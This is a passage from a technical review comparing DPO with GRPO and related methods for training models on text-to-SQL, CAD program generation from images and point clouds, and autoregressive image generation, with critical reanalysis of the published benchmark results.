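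Near-identical pairs may be part of the problem, as with JSON records. A right and a wrong query can differ in just one column or condition, while two written solutions usually differ in many places. The reference queries average 44 tokens, and the solutions with reasoning average 404. This explanation is a guess, because the study does not report how the probability of the chosen queries changed. But adding an SFT term, which directly supports the chosen answer, helped more than any other fix tried on bare queries, raising accuracy from 58.8 to 60.0 per cent. Another preference method, KTO, reached 59.8 per cent, whereas raising or lowering $\beta$ and taking pairs from a smaller model all reduced accuracy.

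The gain does not depend on a stronger model writing the reasoning. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the training solutions itself, SFT reached 54.3 per cent and DPO raised this to 60.6, still above the 59.0 without reasoning. With solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SFT reached only 40.9 per cent. DPO raised this by 18 points to 59.1, which is only about where SFT on bare queries would have left the policy. The comparison does not control for the number of training examples, since the SFT data had 16 solutions per question with reasoning and just one query without it.

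Reasoning helped DPO most with mistakes that take several steps to avoid. For example, when two tables connect only through a third, a model may try to join them directly. With reasoning, DPO fixed 32 per cent of the SFT model's join errors, compared with 16 per cent without it. Sampling more answers improved DPO only when the answers included reasoning.

Text-to-SQL systems trained with GRPO commonly require the policy to reason before it answers. If the DPO baseline writes only the query, GRPO's advantage may come from the reasoning rather than the training method.

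### Repeated rounds of DPO in ExCoT

Zhai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ExCoT*, found the same pattern in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. When the model wrote only the query, it scored 57.37 per cent on BIRD before SFT, 62.03 after SFT and 59.97 after DPO. They describe the DPO result as a small gain because they compare it with the score before SFT, but it is about two points below the score after SFT. With detailed reasoning, the model's score rose from 58.14 per cent after SFT to 68.51 after three rounds of DPO.

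Execution provided all the labels in those three rounds. They worked as follows.

1. GPT-4o wrote up to 32 solutions per question without seeing the reference query. A program ran the queries, and the correct solutions became the SFT data.
2. In an off-policy round, which uses another model's answers, DPO trained on pairs of GPT-4o's right and wrong solutions.
3. In each of two on-policy rounds, the latest version of the policy wrote up to 32 new solutions per question. The program ran these too and formed new pairs for DPO.

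This is a slow form of semi-online training, with only two changes of samples. The team also tried other combinations of rounds.

| DPO rounds after SFT | BIRD (%) | Spider (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One off-policy | 66.30 | 82.49 |
| Two on-policy | 66.30 | 84.16 |
| Three on-policy | 67.08 | 86.21 |
| One off-policy, then two on-policy | 68.51 | 86.59 |

Training on fresh answers from the policy clearly helped on Spider, where two on-policy rounds added 4.1 points to the off-policy result, or nearly four standard errors. The same rounds added 2.2 points on BIRD, or about 1.3 standard errors. Using GPT-4o's answers or the policy's own in the first of three rounds mattered less, with a difference of 1.4 points on BIRD and 0.4 on Spider, both within sampling error.

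Sampling new answers from the policy can produce preference pairs for questions that previously had none. All 32 of GPT-4o's solutions to a hard question about the school with the highest average SAT reading score were wrong, so there was no correct answer to pair with a wrong one. After training on pairs from other questions, the policy got it right once in 32 attempts, and after an on-policy round it got it right five times. But many other questions stopped providing pairs as the policy improved. The number of pairs fell from over 2,000 at the start to about 560 before a third on-policy round, which brought little or no further gain.

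The choice of pairs mattered most when GPT-4o wrote the answers. Pairing the correct and incorrect solutions that differed most gave 66.30 per cent on BIRD, compared with 64.08 for random pairs and 61.99 for the most similar pairs. This is consistent with the problems that near-identical pairs can cause. When the policy wrote the answers, the most similar pairs did best, but the three choices were within 0.9 points of each other.

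*ExCoT* shows that a model trained with DPO can learn a great deal from the results of running its SQL queries. The three rounds of DPO took 160 GPU hours, compared with 448 for SFT. Zhai and colleagues left GRPO for future work, so the paper doesn't show whether the model would have learned more with it.

### GRPO systems and their scores

Liu, Li and colleagues considered online training infeasible for text-to-SQL because running queries takes so much memory and processor time. Several teams did it anyway in 2025 and 2026. Much of their work has gone into rewards that give different wrong queries different scores, so that GRPO can still learn from a group with no correct query.

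Pourreza and colleagues add several partial rewards to the one for a correct result. A query earns separate rewards for running without an error, using the right tables and columns, and resembling the wording of the reference query. A judge model also grades queries that return the wrong result, and a further reward is given for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format.

For tables and columns, the reward is the number of items that both queries use, divided by the number that either uses. In the example above, the correct query uses the singer table and the columns for name, country and age. The query that omits the country uses three of these four items and gets 0.75. *Reasoning-SQL* weights the rewards so that no wrong query can score higher than a right one. DPO could use the same partial rewards to rank wrong queries, but the paper's baselines use SFT.

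*Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that revises its query over several turns. During training, a program compares each attempt with the reference query and points out errors, such as a missing join. The reward depends partly on how much closer the last query is to the reference than the first. On its own, this would encourage the model to start with a bad query and then improve it, but the reward for a correct query also shrinks with every extra turn. The method raised the execution accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model by 8.5 points on average across BIRD and Spider. Test-suite accuracy on Spider's development questions rose by 6.3 points, so the improvement isn't only from queries that return the right result by chance.

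*Progress-SQL* compares its system with six other reinforcement-learning systems built on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, including *Reasoning-SQL*, *Reward-SQL* and SQL-R1. Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 is another system of this kind. Sharing a starting model makes such comparisons fairer but does not isolate the effect of the training algorithm. Liu, Li and colleagues used the same model for one of their DPO runs, and the published BIRD scores can be compared.

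| Algorithm | Study | Single answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Zhang, Fan and colleagues | 59.6 |
| DPO | Liu, Li and colleagues | 63.4 |
| GRPO | Zhang, Fan and colleagues | 59.7 |
| GRPO | Pourreza and colleagues | 64.0 |
| GRPO, with schema filter | Zhang, Fan and colleagues | 66.4 |

The two DPO scores, 59.6 and 63.4, differ by 3.8 points, and the two GRPO scores without the filter, 59.7 and 64.0, differ by 4.3. Depending on which scores are compared, GRPO can appear 4.4 points better than DPO or 3.7 points worse. Within *Reward-SQL*, GRPO scores 0.1 points higher than DPO.

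The prompt is one likely cause of these differences. The schema filter in the last row is a language model that removes irrelevant tables and columns before the question reaches the policy, and it added 6.7 points without changing the policy. Liu, Li and colleagues also filtered tables and columns, using a trained classifier, and searched the database for values that matched the question. Their model scored 60.8 per cent after SFT with reasoning alone, more than either DPO or GRPO achieved in *Reward-SQL* without the filter. The training data also differed, because Pourreza and colleagues had removed the suspect BIRD items.

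Scores from models of different sizes are even harder to compare. *ExCoT* reached 68.51 per cent with 70 billion parameters, while *Reward-SQL* reached 68.9 per cent with 7 billion by generating 32 answers and choosing one. The difference between these scores is not evidence that either DPO or GRPO works better.

### A failed PPO run is not a test of GRPO

Hampp and colleagues compared PPO, DPO and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. The training pairs contained queries from other models, ranked by execution results and by a 70-billion-parameter judge model.

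| Method | Model and benchmark | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | CodeLlama-7B, Spider | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| DPO, pairs from eight models | CodeLlama-7B, Spider | 46.0 | 3.0 |
| DPO, pairs from one model | CodeLlama-7B, Spider | 46.0 | 36.0 |
| ORPO | Granite-20B, BIRD | 65.1 | 64.6 |

PPO often reduced the 7-billion-parameter model to repetitive gibberish or empty answers. Hampp and colleagues conclude that ORPO is a stable alternative that scales to 20 billion parameters. ORPO was stable, but it didn't improve overall accuracy. It raised the score on BIRD's hardest questions from 44.4 to 47.2 per cent, a gain of only about four questions, and slightly lowered it on the others. Since ORPO ran on a different model and benchmark, the experiment can't show that it would have avoided the collapse at 7 billion parameters, or that PPO would have failed at 20 billion.

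They describe DPO as much more stable than PPO, yet training with it lowered accuracy by 10 points with one set of pairs and eliminated almost all of it with the other. The policy had written none of the answers in these pairs, and the paper notes that DPO had no written reasoning to show where a query went wrong. Both conditions differ from those in *ExCoT*, where DPO worked well.

GRPO is a variant of PPO, but the PPO result may not apply to it because the rewards differed. The PPO policy learned from a reward model's predictions, while the GRPO runs in *Reward-SQL* and *Reasoning-SQL* also checked each query by running it. A policy can exploit errors in a learned reward model, and Hampp and colleagues found that a reward model trained on queries from several models did not work well on queries from another source. They blame the PPO policy's collapse on sparse right-or-wrong rewards, but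 that explanation fits poorly because their reward model gave each query a graded score.

The collapse also depended on the settings. With a batch size of 1, PPO ended at 0 per cent, but with a batch size of 32 it reached 42 per cent, close to the original 46 per cent. A failure in the network that PPO uses to predict expected reward would not affect GRPO, which has no such network. In *Reward-SQL*, GRPO improved a 7-billion-parameter model by five points, so a model of that size can learn SQL through GRPO without collapsing.

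## CAD programs from images and point clouds

A program that builds a 3D shape can be almost right, unlike a SQL query, which either returns the right rows or doesn't. In computer-aided design (CAD), engineers build a part through a series of drawing and shaping steps, which they can edit later. *cadrille* (Kolodiazhnyi, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write these steps as a Python program from images or scans of a part. It compared DPO with Dr. CPPO, a variant of GRPO, using the same computed reward for both. The model trained with Dr. CPPO built more accurate shapes on every dataset, but it learned from new programs throughout training, while the DPO model learned from five stored programs per part.

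### Scoring a shape

The model, also called cadrille, builds on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model. It takes either four views of a part, a text description or a point cloud (a set of points on the part's surface), and writes a script for CadQuery, a Python library for CAD. The script might draw a circle, extend it into a cylinder and cut a hole.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the volume that the generated shape and the target share, divided by the volume that at least one of them occupies. Suppose the target is a plate measuring 10 by 10 by 1 with a round hole of radius 1, which removes about 3 of the plate's 100 units of volume. A program that leaves out the hole gets an IoU of 0.97, and one that cuts the hole but makes the plate twice as thick gets 0.5. IoU can be computed without a judge model, but a missing detail lowers it very little.

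The invalidity ratio is the percentage of programs that don't produce a valid shape. The reward covers both measures by giving a valid program ten times its IoU and an invalid one −10. Training can break down if the reward doesn't score failures. *CAD-Coder* (2025), which generates CAD programs from text, tried GRPO with a reward based only on the distance between the two surfaces. After about 200 steps, the model began to write invalid code, which this reward could not score, and training stopped early.

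### The two runs

Both runs started from a model that had already had SFT on about a million computer-generated CAD programs. To adapt it to parts designed by people, Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues added human-made programs from the DeepCAD collection to the SFT data, but IoU on images fell from 86.1 to 85.6 per cent on DeepCAD itself and from 56.1 to 53.1 per cent on CC3D, a set of scans of real objects. They attribute the drop to differences between the operations in the two sets of programs.

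The reward avoids this problem because it requires only the target shape, not a program that builds it. *Ortho2CAD* (2026), which works from engineering drawings, gives the same reason for using reinforcement learning. DPO shares this advantage when its labels come from the reward. For both runs, the team used shapes from DeepCAD and from Fusion360, which is smaller but has more complex parts, and showed the model only images. They kept only the hard cases, about 53,000 parts for which three programs from the SFT model had an average reward below 7.5.

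Before DPO training, the SFT model generated five programs per part. Each training step took two of the five at random and treated the one with the higher reward as the chosen answer. After ten passes over the data, the team replaced the reference model with the current policy and trained for another ten. This let the policy move further from the SFT model, but training still used the original five programs per part.

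Dr. CPPO combines two variants of GRPO, Dr. GRPO and CPPO. Like Dr. GRPO, it doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, and it has no reference model. It also trains only on the answers with the largest absolute advantages, as CPPO does. In each of 20 passes, the current policy generated 16 new programs per part, and the update used four of them.

| Test input | Training | DeepCAD IoU (%) | DeepCAD invalid (%) | Fusion360 IoU (%) | Fusion360 invalid (%) | CC3D IoU (%) | CC3D invalid (%) |
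|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SFT | 86.1 | 1.5 | 77.6 | 3.2 | 56.1 | 7.7 |
| Images | SFT, then DPO | 86.9 | 1.8 | 78.5 | 1.7 | 56.0 | 3.9 |
| Images | SFT, then Dr. CPPO | 92.2 | 0.0 | 84.6 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.1 |
| Point clouds | SFT | 87.1 | 2.1 | 79.8 | 2.8 | 61.8 | 5.9 |
| Point clouds | SFT, then DPO | 88.1 | 0.7 | 80.9 | 1.3 | 61.3 | 2.6 |
| Point clouds | SFT, then Dr. CPPO | 90.2 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 0.2 | 67.9 | 0.2 |

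DPO roughly halved the number of invalid programs in most cases but hardly changed IoU. Dr. CPPO almost eliminated invalid programs and raised IoU by 3 to 9 points, with the largest gain on CC3D, which neither run had trained on. Training with Dr. CPPO on images alone also improved results from point clouds by 3 to 6 points, so the policy had learned more than image interpretation.

Sampling error can't explain the nine-point lead on CC3D. With 2,973 scans, the lead is about seven standard errors even if every score is either 0 or 100, which is the worst case for random variation. However, the paper reports no repeated training runs. Kabisov, Savrasov and colleagues (2026), in *CADENA*, tested the published cadrille model and got the same 92.2 per cent on DeepCAD, which confirms the measurement but doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. They also found that the differences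 between recent systems on DeepCAD are comparable to the noise of the evaluation, so DPO's gain of 0.8 points on that benchmark is weak evidence that it helps.

The IoU averages leave out invalid programs, which favours the SFT and DPO models. If each invalid program counted as zero, the image scores on CC3D would be 51.8 per cent after SFT, 53.8 after DPO and 64.9 after Dr. CPPO. DPO would then show a small gain over SFT, and Dr. CPPO's lead over DPO would grow from 9 to 11 points.

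On images, DPO also seems to have produced a few very bad shapes. The Chamfer distance measures how far apart two surfaces are, using points sampled from each. On DeepCAD images, its average was 0.81 after SFT, 1.35 after DPO and 0.43 after Dr. CPPO, while the median was the same after DPO as after SFT. (The SFT average comes from a version of the model that had also trained on text.)

### What a pair leaves out

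Suppose the policy writes four programs for one part. Three have IoUs of 0.92, 0.90 and 0.60, and the fourth is invalid. The mean reward of all four is 3.55.

| Program | Reward | Dr. CPPO advantage | DPO wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU 0.92 | 9.2 | +5.65 | +3 |
| IoU 0.90 | 9.0 | +5.45 | +1 |
| IoU 0.60 | 6.0 | +2.45 | −1 |
| Invalid | −10 | −13.55 | −3 |

DPO treats the pair of 0.92 and 0.90, whose rewards differ by 0.2, like the pair of 0.92 and the invalid program, whose rewards differ by 19.2. The last column counts each program's wins and losses over all six pairs. At the start of training, when every pair has the same weight, DPO pushes each program up or down in proportion to these numbers. It pushes the second-best program up only a third as strongly as the best, although the two shapes are almost equally good.

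The program with an IoU of 0.60 gets a positive advantage only because another program failed. If the fourth program were valid with an IoU of 0.50, the advantages would be +1.9, +1.7, −1.3 and −2.3, while the DPO column would stay the same. Under Dr. CPPO, groups with failures therefore have the most influence, and accuracy matters more once failures become rare. (The example keeps all four programs. Dr. CPPO would drop those with the smallest advantages.)

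*Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which trains a policy to choose settings for AI agents, reports that near-ties in reward between configurations gave DPO noisy labels, which made training unstable. In cadrille, the labels are exact, but DPO treats a difference of 0.02 in IoU as a full preference even though it may not matter to an engineer. Developers can discard such pairs, but Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues did not try this, nor did they run Dr. CPPO with rewards reduced to ranks, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the gap comes from losing the reward sizes.

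### Stored programs and new ones

Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues give a different explanation, arguing that DPO can't exceed the quality of the best stored program for each part without new samples. This overstates the limit, because a policy can apply what it learns from one part to another. In *ExCoT*, training with DPO on other questions enabled the policy to solve a SQL question for which every earlier sample had been wrong.

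DPO probably didn't reach the supposed limit here either. On DeepCAD point clouds, cadrille after SFT and the earlier model CAD-Recode both have an IoU of 87.1 per cent. Choosing the better of two CAD-Recode programs raises its IoU to 89.9 per cent, and choosing the best of ten raises it to 92.0. Training cadrille with DPO, using five stored programs per part, raised its IoU to 88.1. The comparison is rough because the DPO training used images of other parts, but it suggests that the SFT model could already write better programs and that DPO did not make it write them reliably.

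DPO's IoU on DeepCAD images was 77.3 per cent with two stored programs per part, 86.2 per cent with three and 86.9 per cent with five. The result with two was nine points below the SFT model. Two programs make only one pair, which the policy saw in every pass. The team concluded that five programs were enough. That may be true of programs from the SFT model, but the comparison doesn't show what DPO could have learned from programs written by the policy as it improved.

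Dr. CPPO also used far more computation to generate programs, producing 320 per part over the 20 passes, compared with five for DPO. It made three updates on each batch, and its learning rate was three times as high. All the runs used eight H100 GPUs, but the paper gives no training times. When trained on about a fifth of the parts, Dr. CPPO scored 89.0 per cent on DeepCAD images and 59.8 per cent on CC3D, more than DPO did with the full set. However, 6.3 per cent of its programs for CC3D were invalid, compared with 3.9 per cent after DPO.

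Like the chart-to-code study, the CAD study did not test online DPO on pairs from the new programs. Lanchantin and colleagues ran a similar experiment in mathematics, which separated the effect of fresh samples from that of the loss.

### DPO with two rounds of samples

*Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (Casey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this experiment on a related task. CAD parts usually begin as flat sketches of points, lines and curves. Constraints such as "these lines are perpendicular" preserve a sketch's intended shape when an engineer changes a dimension. The model adds the constraints, and a solver from the CAD program Autodesk Fusion checks the result. A sketch is fully constrained when nothing in it can move freely.

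DPO training ran for two rounds. In each round, the policy generated eight new answers per sketch and was trained on pairs of them. The chosen answer had to constrain the sketch fully, and the rejected answer had to leave more than a tenth of the curves unconstrained, to avoid near-ties. GRPO used eight new answers per sketch at every step, as did RLOO, a similar method that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. The team also tested two rounds of expert iteration, which applies SFT to the policy's own successful answers.

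| Training | Fully constrained (%) | Passes all checks, one attempt (%) | Passes all checks, eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 |
| DPO, two rounds | 64.9 | 59.4 | 68.3 |
| Expert iteration, two rounds | 71.7 | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GRPO | 91.6 | 81.5 | 83.4 |
| RLOO | 93.1 | 83.6 | 85.0 |

DPO nearly doubled the share of fully constrained sketches, a much larger gain than in cadrille, but it finished 27 points behind GRPO. Casey and colleagues attribute the gap to online training. This is plausible, since two rounds of DPO are still far from online, but the feedback also differed. GRPO's reward gave credit for partly constrained sketches and penalised distorted ones, and an extra penalty applied to the individual constraints that caused errors. DPO's pairs contained none of this detail. Expert iteration did better than DPO without using any rejected answers, so infrequent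 sampling can't be the only reason for DPO's lower score. The team suggests that DPO had less usable data, since each success needed a matching failure on the same sketch.

GRPO made the answers more alike. On average, 34 per cent of its eight answers to a sketch were distinct, compared with 53 per cent for DPO. Seven extra attempts therefore raised GRPO's success rate by only 2 points, while DPO's rose by 9. Online training was also slow, taking about three days on eight H100 GPUs for one pass over the 2.8 million sketches. Roughly half of that time was spent converting outputs and waiting for the solver.

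### GRPO against Dr. CPPO

Dr. CPPO's success doesn't show that its changes to GRPO helped. *PrimitiveCAD* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared it with standard GRPO, using the same reward for both. The model turns point clouds into CadQuery programs. A valid program earns 0.6 times its IoU plus 0.4 times a score for matching the target's lines, arcs and circles, which increases the penalty for a missing hole. An invalid program gets −10. The paper reports the best and worst of ten programs generated for each part.

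| Training | IoU, best of ten (%) | IoU, worst of ten (%) | Invalid, worst of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 89.5 | 76.2 | 3.88 |
| SFT, then Dr. CPPO | 89.4 | 81.2 | 1.10 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 89.6 | 82.3 | 0.87 |

GRPO beat DPO by 1.1 points of IoU in the worst case and 0.2 in the best. The paper reports no repeated runs, so a lead this small is weak evidence that GRPO is better. Both methods made bad programs rarer but barely changed the best of ten, which fits the view that the SFT model could already write good programs.

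Gao and colleagues suggest that Dr. CPPO did worse because it ignores the answers in the middle of each group. The scale of the reward may also have contributed. Their valid programs score between 0 and 1, compared with 0 to 10 in cadrille, but the penalty for failure is the same. If the three valid programs in the earlier example scored 0.92, 0.90 and 0.60 under this reward, then without division by the standard deviation, the failed program would have an advantage of −8.1, and the worst program in the group without a failure would have one of only −0.23. Failures would then outweigh inaccurate shapes by about 35 to 1, compared with 6 to 1 in cadrille. Standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, gives advantages of −1.7 and −1.3, so it still learns about accuracy from groups without failures. Using the same reward for both methods may therefore have put Dr. CPPO at a disadvantage.

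Results from *CADENA* also suggest that dropping most of the samples in a group need not do much harm. Its model builds a part one operation at a time and compares the unfinished shape with the target after each step. Kabisov and colleagues sampled 32 candidates per step and kept only the two with the strongest advantages, but they did divide by the standard deviation. On MCB, a collection of mechanical parts, IoU rose from 75.2 per cent after SFT to 88.2 after this training, and invalid programs fell from 12.0 to 0.7 per cent. They did not test a version that kept all 32 candidates, so the effect of dropping the other 30 is unknown.

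The starting model can matter as much as the algorithm. On Fusion360, *PrimitiveCAD* reached 84.9 per cent after SFT alone, about the same as cadrille after Dr. CPPO. Among systems that work from text, cadrille lists an average Chamfer distance of 19.9 for CADFusion, which used DPO, and 6.54 for *CAD-Coder*, which used GRPO. After SFT, with neither method, cadrille itself scored 3.95, better than both, so the gap between the other two is not clear evidence that GRPO works better than DPO.

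### What the reward can miss

IoU is exact, but it doesn't measure everything an engineer needs. A many-sided prism can fill almost the same space as a cylinder, yet its program has no radius to edit. Kabisov and colleagues therefore also compare the directions that the predicted and reference surfaces face. On this measure, cadrille scored 94.8 out of 100 on DeepCAD but 49.8 on their own benchmark of harder mechanical parts.

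On a sample of 1,000 MCB parts, using that measure as the reward raised the surface score from 68.6 to 72.9 but lowered IoU from 80.3 to 75.9 per cent. With IoU as the reward, the same starting model improved on both, reaching a surface score of 70.3 and an IoU of 87.5 per cent. Reward design also had a large effect in *PhyCAD* (2026), which uses GRPO to generate parts that must meet physical as well as geometric requirements. Changing from a flat to a hierarchical form of GRPO training raised its joint score from 18.8 to 39.5, while the share of valid programs stayed at about 98 per cent.

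## Images generated token by token

A program can compute exactly how much two CAD shapes overlap, but not how well a picture matches "a red sports car and a black leather seat". Developers therefore usually train image generators on scores from other models. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used such scores to train the same image generator with DPO and with GRPO, on the same prompts and for about the same time. DPO did better on prompts like those in training, and GRPO did slightly better on prompts of another kind. In experiments on other kinds of image generator, GRPO has mostly scored higher on the reward that both methods train on.

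### How Janus-Pro generates an image

Tong and colleagues used Janus-Pro, an open model that can both answer questions about images and generate them. Rao and Rachuri (2026) explain in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* that the model represents an image as a grid of 24 by 24 tokens, 576 in all. Each token is one of 16,384 entries in a learned codebook of visual patterns. The model generates these tokens one at a time, as it does with text, and a decoder turns the grid into pixels.

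The probability of an image is therefore the product of 576 token probabilities, and both losses apply unchanged. If training makes every token of the chosen image 1 per cent more probable, the image's log-ratio is $576\times\log 1.01=5.7$, and the image becomes about 300 times as probable. With $\beta=0.1$ and a rejected image whose probability stays the same, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.447. GRPO gives all 576 tokens the same advantage, so it reinforces the background of a good picture as strongly as the car.

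### The same prompts, rewards and training time

The training set was 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of detailed prompts about colours, shapes, textures and the relations between objects. For DPO, Janus-Pro generated four images per prompt before training, and the images with the highest and lowest rewards became the chosen and rejected examples. For GRPO, the current policy generated four new images per prompt during training. With HPS, one of the reward models, the whole procedure took 2.99 hours for DPO and 2.92 hours for GRPO on eight A100 GPUs. Generating the images took half of DPO's time.

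Tong and colleagues repeated the comparison with five rewards. HPS and ImageReward are models trained on people's rankings of images. UnifiedReward and the "fine-tuned ORM" are vision-language models that grade an image. The metric reward comes from T2I-CompBench's own scoring tools. None of these is an exact check, so the experiment doesn't show which method would do better with an exact verifier.

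The in-domain test used T2I-CompBench. The out-of-domain test was GenEval, whose short prompts all begin with "a photo of" and cover counting, colours and positions. All scores are out of 100.

| Reward | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.56 | 38.56 | 78.04 | 78.04 |
| HPS | 50.49 | 53.90 | 79.18 | 77.31 |
| ImageReward | 49.76 | 55.67 | 79.26 | 77.67 |
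| UnifiedReward | 48.01 | 53.91 | 80.99 | 80.03 |
| Fine-tuned ORM | 53.11 | 55.10 | – | – |
| Metric reward | 50.01 | 57.81 | 79.44 | 78.86 |

DPO led on T2I-CompBench with every reward, by 5.0 points on average. GRPO led on GenEval with every reward tested there, by 1.25 points on average. The paper gives these average leads as 11.53 and 1.14 per cent, which don't follow from its tables. As a share of the other method's score, the leads are about 10 and 1.6 per cent. The paper also mixes units, giving DPO's largest lead as 7.8 per cent, which is a difference in points, and GRPO's largest as 2.42 per cent, which is a relative difference (1.87 points).

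GRPO's lead on GenEval is small, so it needs to be checked against sampling error. Most of the published category scores are consistent with a test of 2,212 images, with 320 to 400 in each of six categories. For example, a score of 98.44 per cent is 315 out of 320. If the images are independent, the standard error is about 0.8 points for an overall score and about 1.2 points for the difference between two scores. The largest lead, with HPS as the reward, is then 1.6 standard errors. The average lead over the four rewards is about two standard errors, if the four comparisons are also independent. This is moderate evidence for a small lead, but it does not account for variation between training runs, which the paper does not report.

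### GRPO counts better and DPO gets colours right

The overall GenEval score hides larger differences that partly cancel. Averaged over the four rewards, the category scores were as follows.

| GenEval category | Before training | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 54.4 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Position | 76.3 | 80.2 | 72.2 |
| Colours of two objects | 63.5 | 63.9 | 70.1 |
| Two objects | 87.6 | 87.4 | 90.4 |
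| Colour of one object | 88.0 | 87.1 | 89.5 |
| Single object | 98.4 | 99.0 | 98.7 |

(For the DPO run with HPS, the paper prints the scores for one and two objects in each other's columns. The table above corrects this.)

GRPO led by 11 points on counting and 8 on position. DPO led by 6 points on giving two objects the right colours, and by 2 to 3 on two other categories. So GRPO did not generalise better in every category. DPO's gains on colour carried over to the new prompts, but the DPO-trained model counted less accurately than it had before training.

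The reward models themselves don't seem to have caused the decline in counting. Tong and colleagues also tested them without any training, by generating four images per prompt and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the counting score from 54 to between 70 and 75, so all three reward models tend to give higher scores to images with the right number of objects. (The paper prints these results under the wrong category, but only counting fits both the numbers and the size of the category.) Selection also gave overall GenEval scores of 82.1 to 84.5, higher than any trained model in the comparison, though it took four times as much computation as generating one image.

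The published in-domain average may overstate DPO's performance because it covers six T2I-CompBench categories but leaves out the one for numbers.

The position scores show more clearly that DPO's in-domain gains did not always carry over to GenEval. With the metric reward, DPO doubled its in-domain score for spatial relations, from 20.2 to 40.8, but its GenEval position score fell by one point. GRPO raised the in-domain score only to 28.7, but its GenEval position score rose by three points. DPO may have learned what the in-domain benchmark's spatial scoring tool rewards, or something specific to that benchmark's longer prompts.

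GRPO seems to have made only limited use of its reward, which may explain why DPO led in-domain. The metric reward comes from the test's own scoring tools, so it should produce the highest test scores. DPO did score 3.9 points higher with it than with HPS, but GRPO scored 0.5 points lower. A low learning rate or a strong KL penalty would limit GRPO in this way, and the paper gives neither setting. It also doesn't report how far each policy moved from the reference model. DPO may have moved further, which would raise the in-domain score and put other abilities at more risk.

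### Changing the reward model

Tong and colleagues conclude that DPO's performance on GenEval depends more on the choice of reward model than GRPO's. Across four reward models, the scores range over 2.7 points for DPO and 1.8 for GRPO. Each score has a standard error of 0.8 points, so sampling error alone would produce ranges of about this size. The variance is 1.52 for the DPO scores and 0.73 for the GRPO scores, compared with 0.67 expected from sampling error. With only four reward models, this twofold difference in variance is weak evidence that DPO is more sensitive. In-domain, GRPO's scores vary more than DPO's, with ranges of 5.1 and 3.9 points.

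They also suggest that a reward model which generalises better produces a policy that generalises better. When they used the reward models to choose the best of four GenEval images, UnifiedReward did best, followed by ImageReward and then HPS. The trained policies ranked in the same order with both DPO and GRPO. UnifiedReward's lead of 1.7 to 2.7 points over the other two is large enough to take seriously, but ImageReward and HPS never differed by more than 0.4 points, so their order isn't meaningful. With GRPO, however, UnifiedReward gave the lowest in-domain score of all five rewards.

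### More images, more prompts and repeated rounds

With HPS as the reward, Tong and colleagues then increased the training budget by generating more images per prompt, having GPT-4o write additional prompts, or repeating the training. In each repeated round, DPO used new pairs from the updated policy, and both methods used the updated policy as the new reference model.

| Setting | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO |
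|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 4 images per prompt | 50.49 | 53.90 | 79.18 | 77.31 |
| 8 images per prompt | 51.06 | 55.17 | 80.29 | 79.24 |
| 12 images per prompt | 51.85 | 54.39 | 78.99 | 77.84 |
| 16 images per prompt | 51.99 | 52.85 | 78.50 | 75.30 |
| Twice the prompts | 50.67 | 54.12 | 80.28 | 78.88 |
| Three times the prompts | 51.11 | 54.30 | 78.21 | 79.25 |
| One further round | 50.71 | 55.07 | 79.35 | 77.63 |
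| Two further rounds | 51.30 | 55.19 | 78.79 | 78.16 |
| Three further rounds | 51.45 | 55.28 | 78.21 | 77.45 |

The paper gives DPO's GenEval score with eight images as 55.17, which is copied from the in-domain score. The category scores average 79.24, which also matches the 1.52 per cent improvement reported in the text.

In-domain, GRPO with 12 images per prompt trained for 8.6 hours and still scored two points below the original three-hour DPO run. On GenEval, DPO with eight images per prompt matched the original GRPO run in 5.3 hours, and with three times the prompts it led GRPO by a point. GRPO's out-of-domain advantage therefore depends on how the developer uses the training budget.

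Generating more images helped DPO only up to a point. With 16 images per prompt, its in-domain score fell below the original run's, and its GenEval score was almost four points lower than with eight images. The best and worst of 16 images differ more than the best and worst of four, and Tong and colleagues think such extreme pairs introduce a bias. GRPO, which learns from all 16, kept improving in-domain, so DPO's lead shrank from 3.4 points with four images to 0.9 with 16. A developer who wants large groups should probably train on more than the two extremes.

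They also warn that DPO's generalisation declines significantly when they repeat the training more than twice, but the drop is from 78.16 to 77.45, less than one standard error of a difference. New pairs did restore DPO's counting, which rose from 48 per cent after the original run to 58 per cent after three further rounds.

### A study in which DPO changed almost nothing

Rao and Rachuri also applied DPO to Janus-Pro and found that it did not improve the images. They built 288 pairs from captioned photographs, with the real photograph as the chosen image and Janus-Pro's picture as the rejected one. In another run, they used 153 pairs in which Janus-Pro generated both images, and the chosen image was the one that CLIP scored as fitting the caption better. They measured the results with a different version of CLIP. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score was 26.87 before training, 26.74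 after training on the photograph pairs, and 26.71 after training on the generated pairs. Neither change is statistically significant.

The DPO loss ended at 0.691, almost unchanged from its starting value of $\log 2=0.693$. With $\beta=0.1$, this means the log-ratios of the two images differed by only about 0.04, a change of less than 0.01 per cent per token when spread over 576 tokens. The KL divergence from the reference model was also small, at 0.041 for a whole image. When Rao and Rachuri trained the same model with the same settings to answer questions about images, using 1,300 pairs of text answers, the loss fell to 0.219 and the KL divergence reached 3.84.

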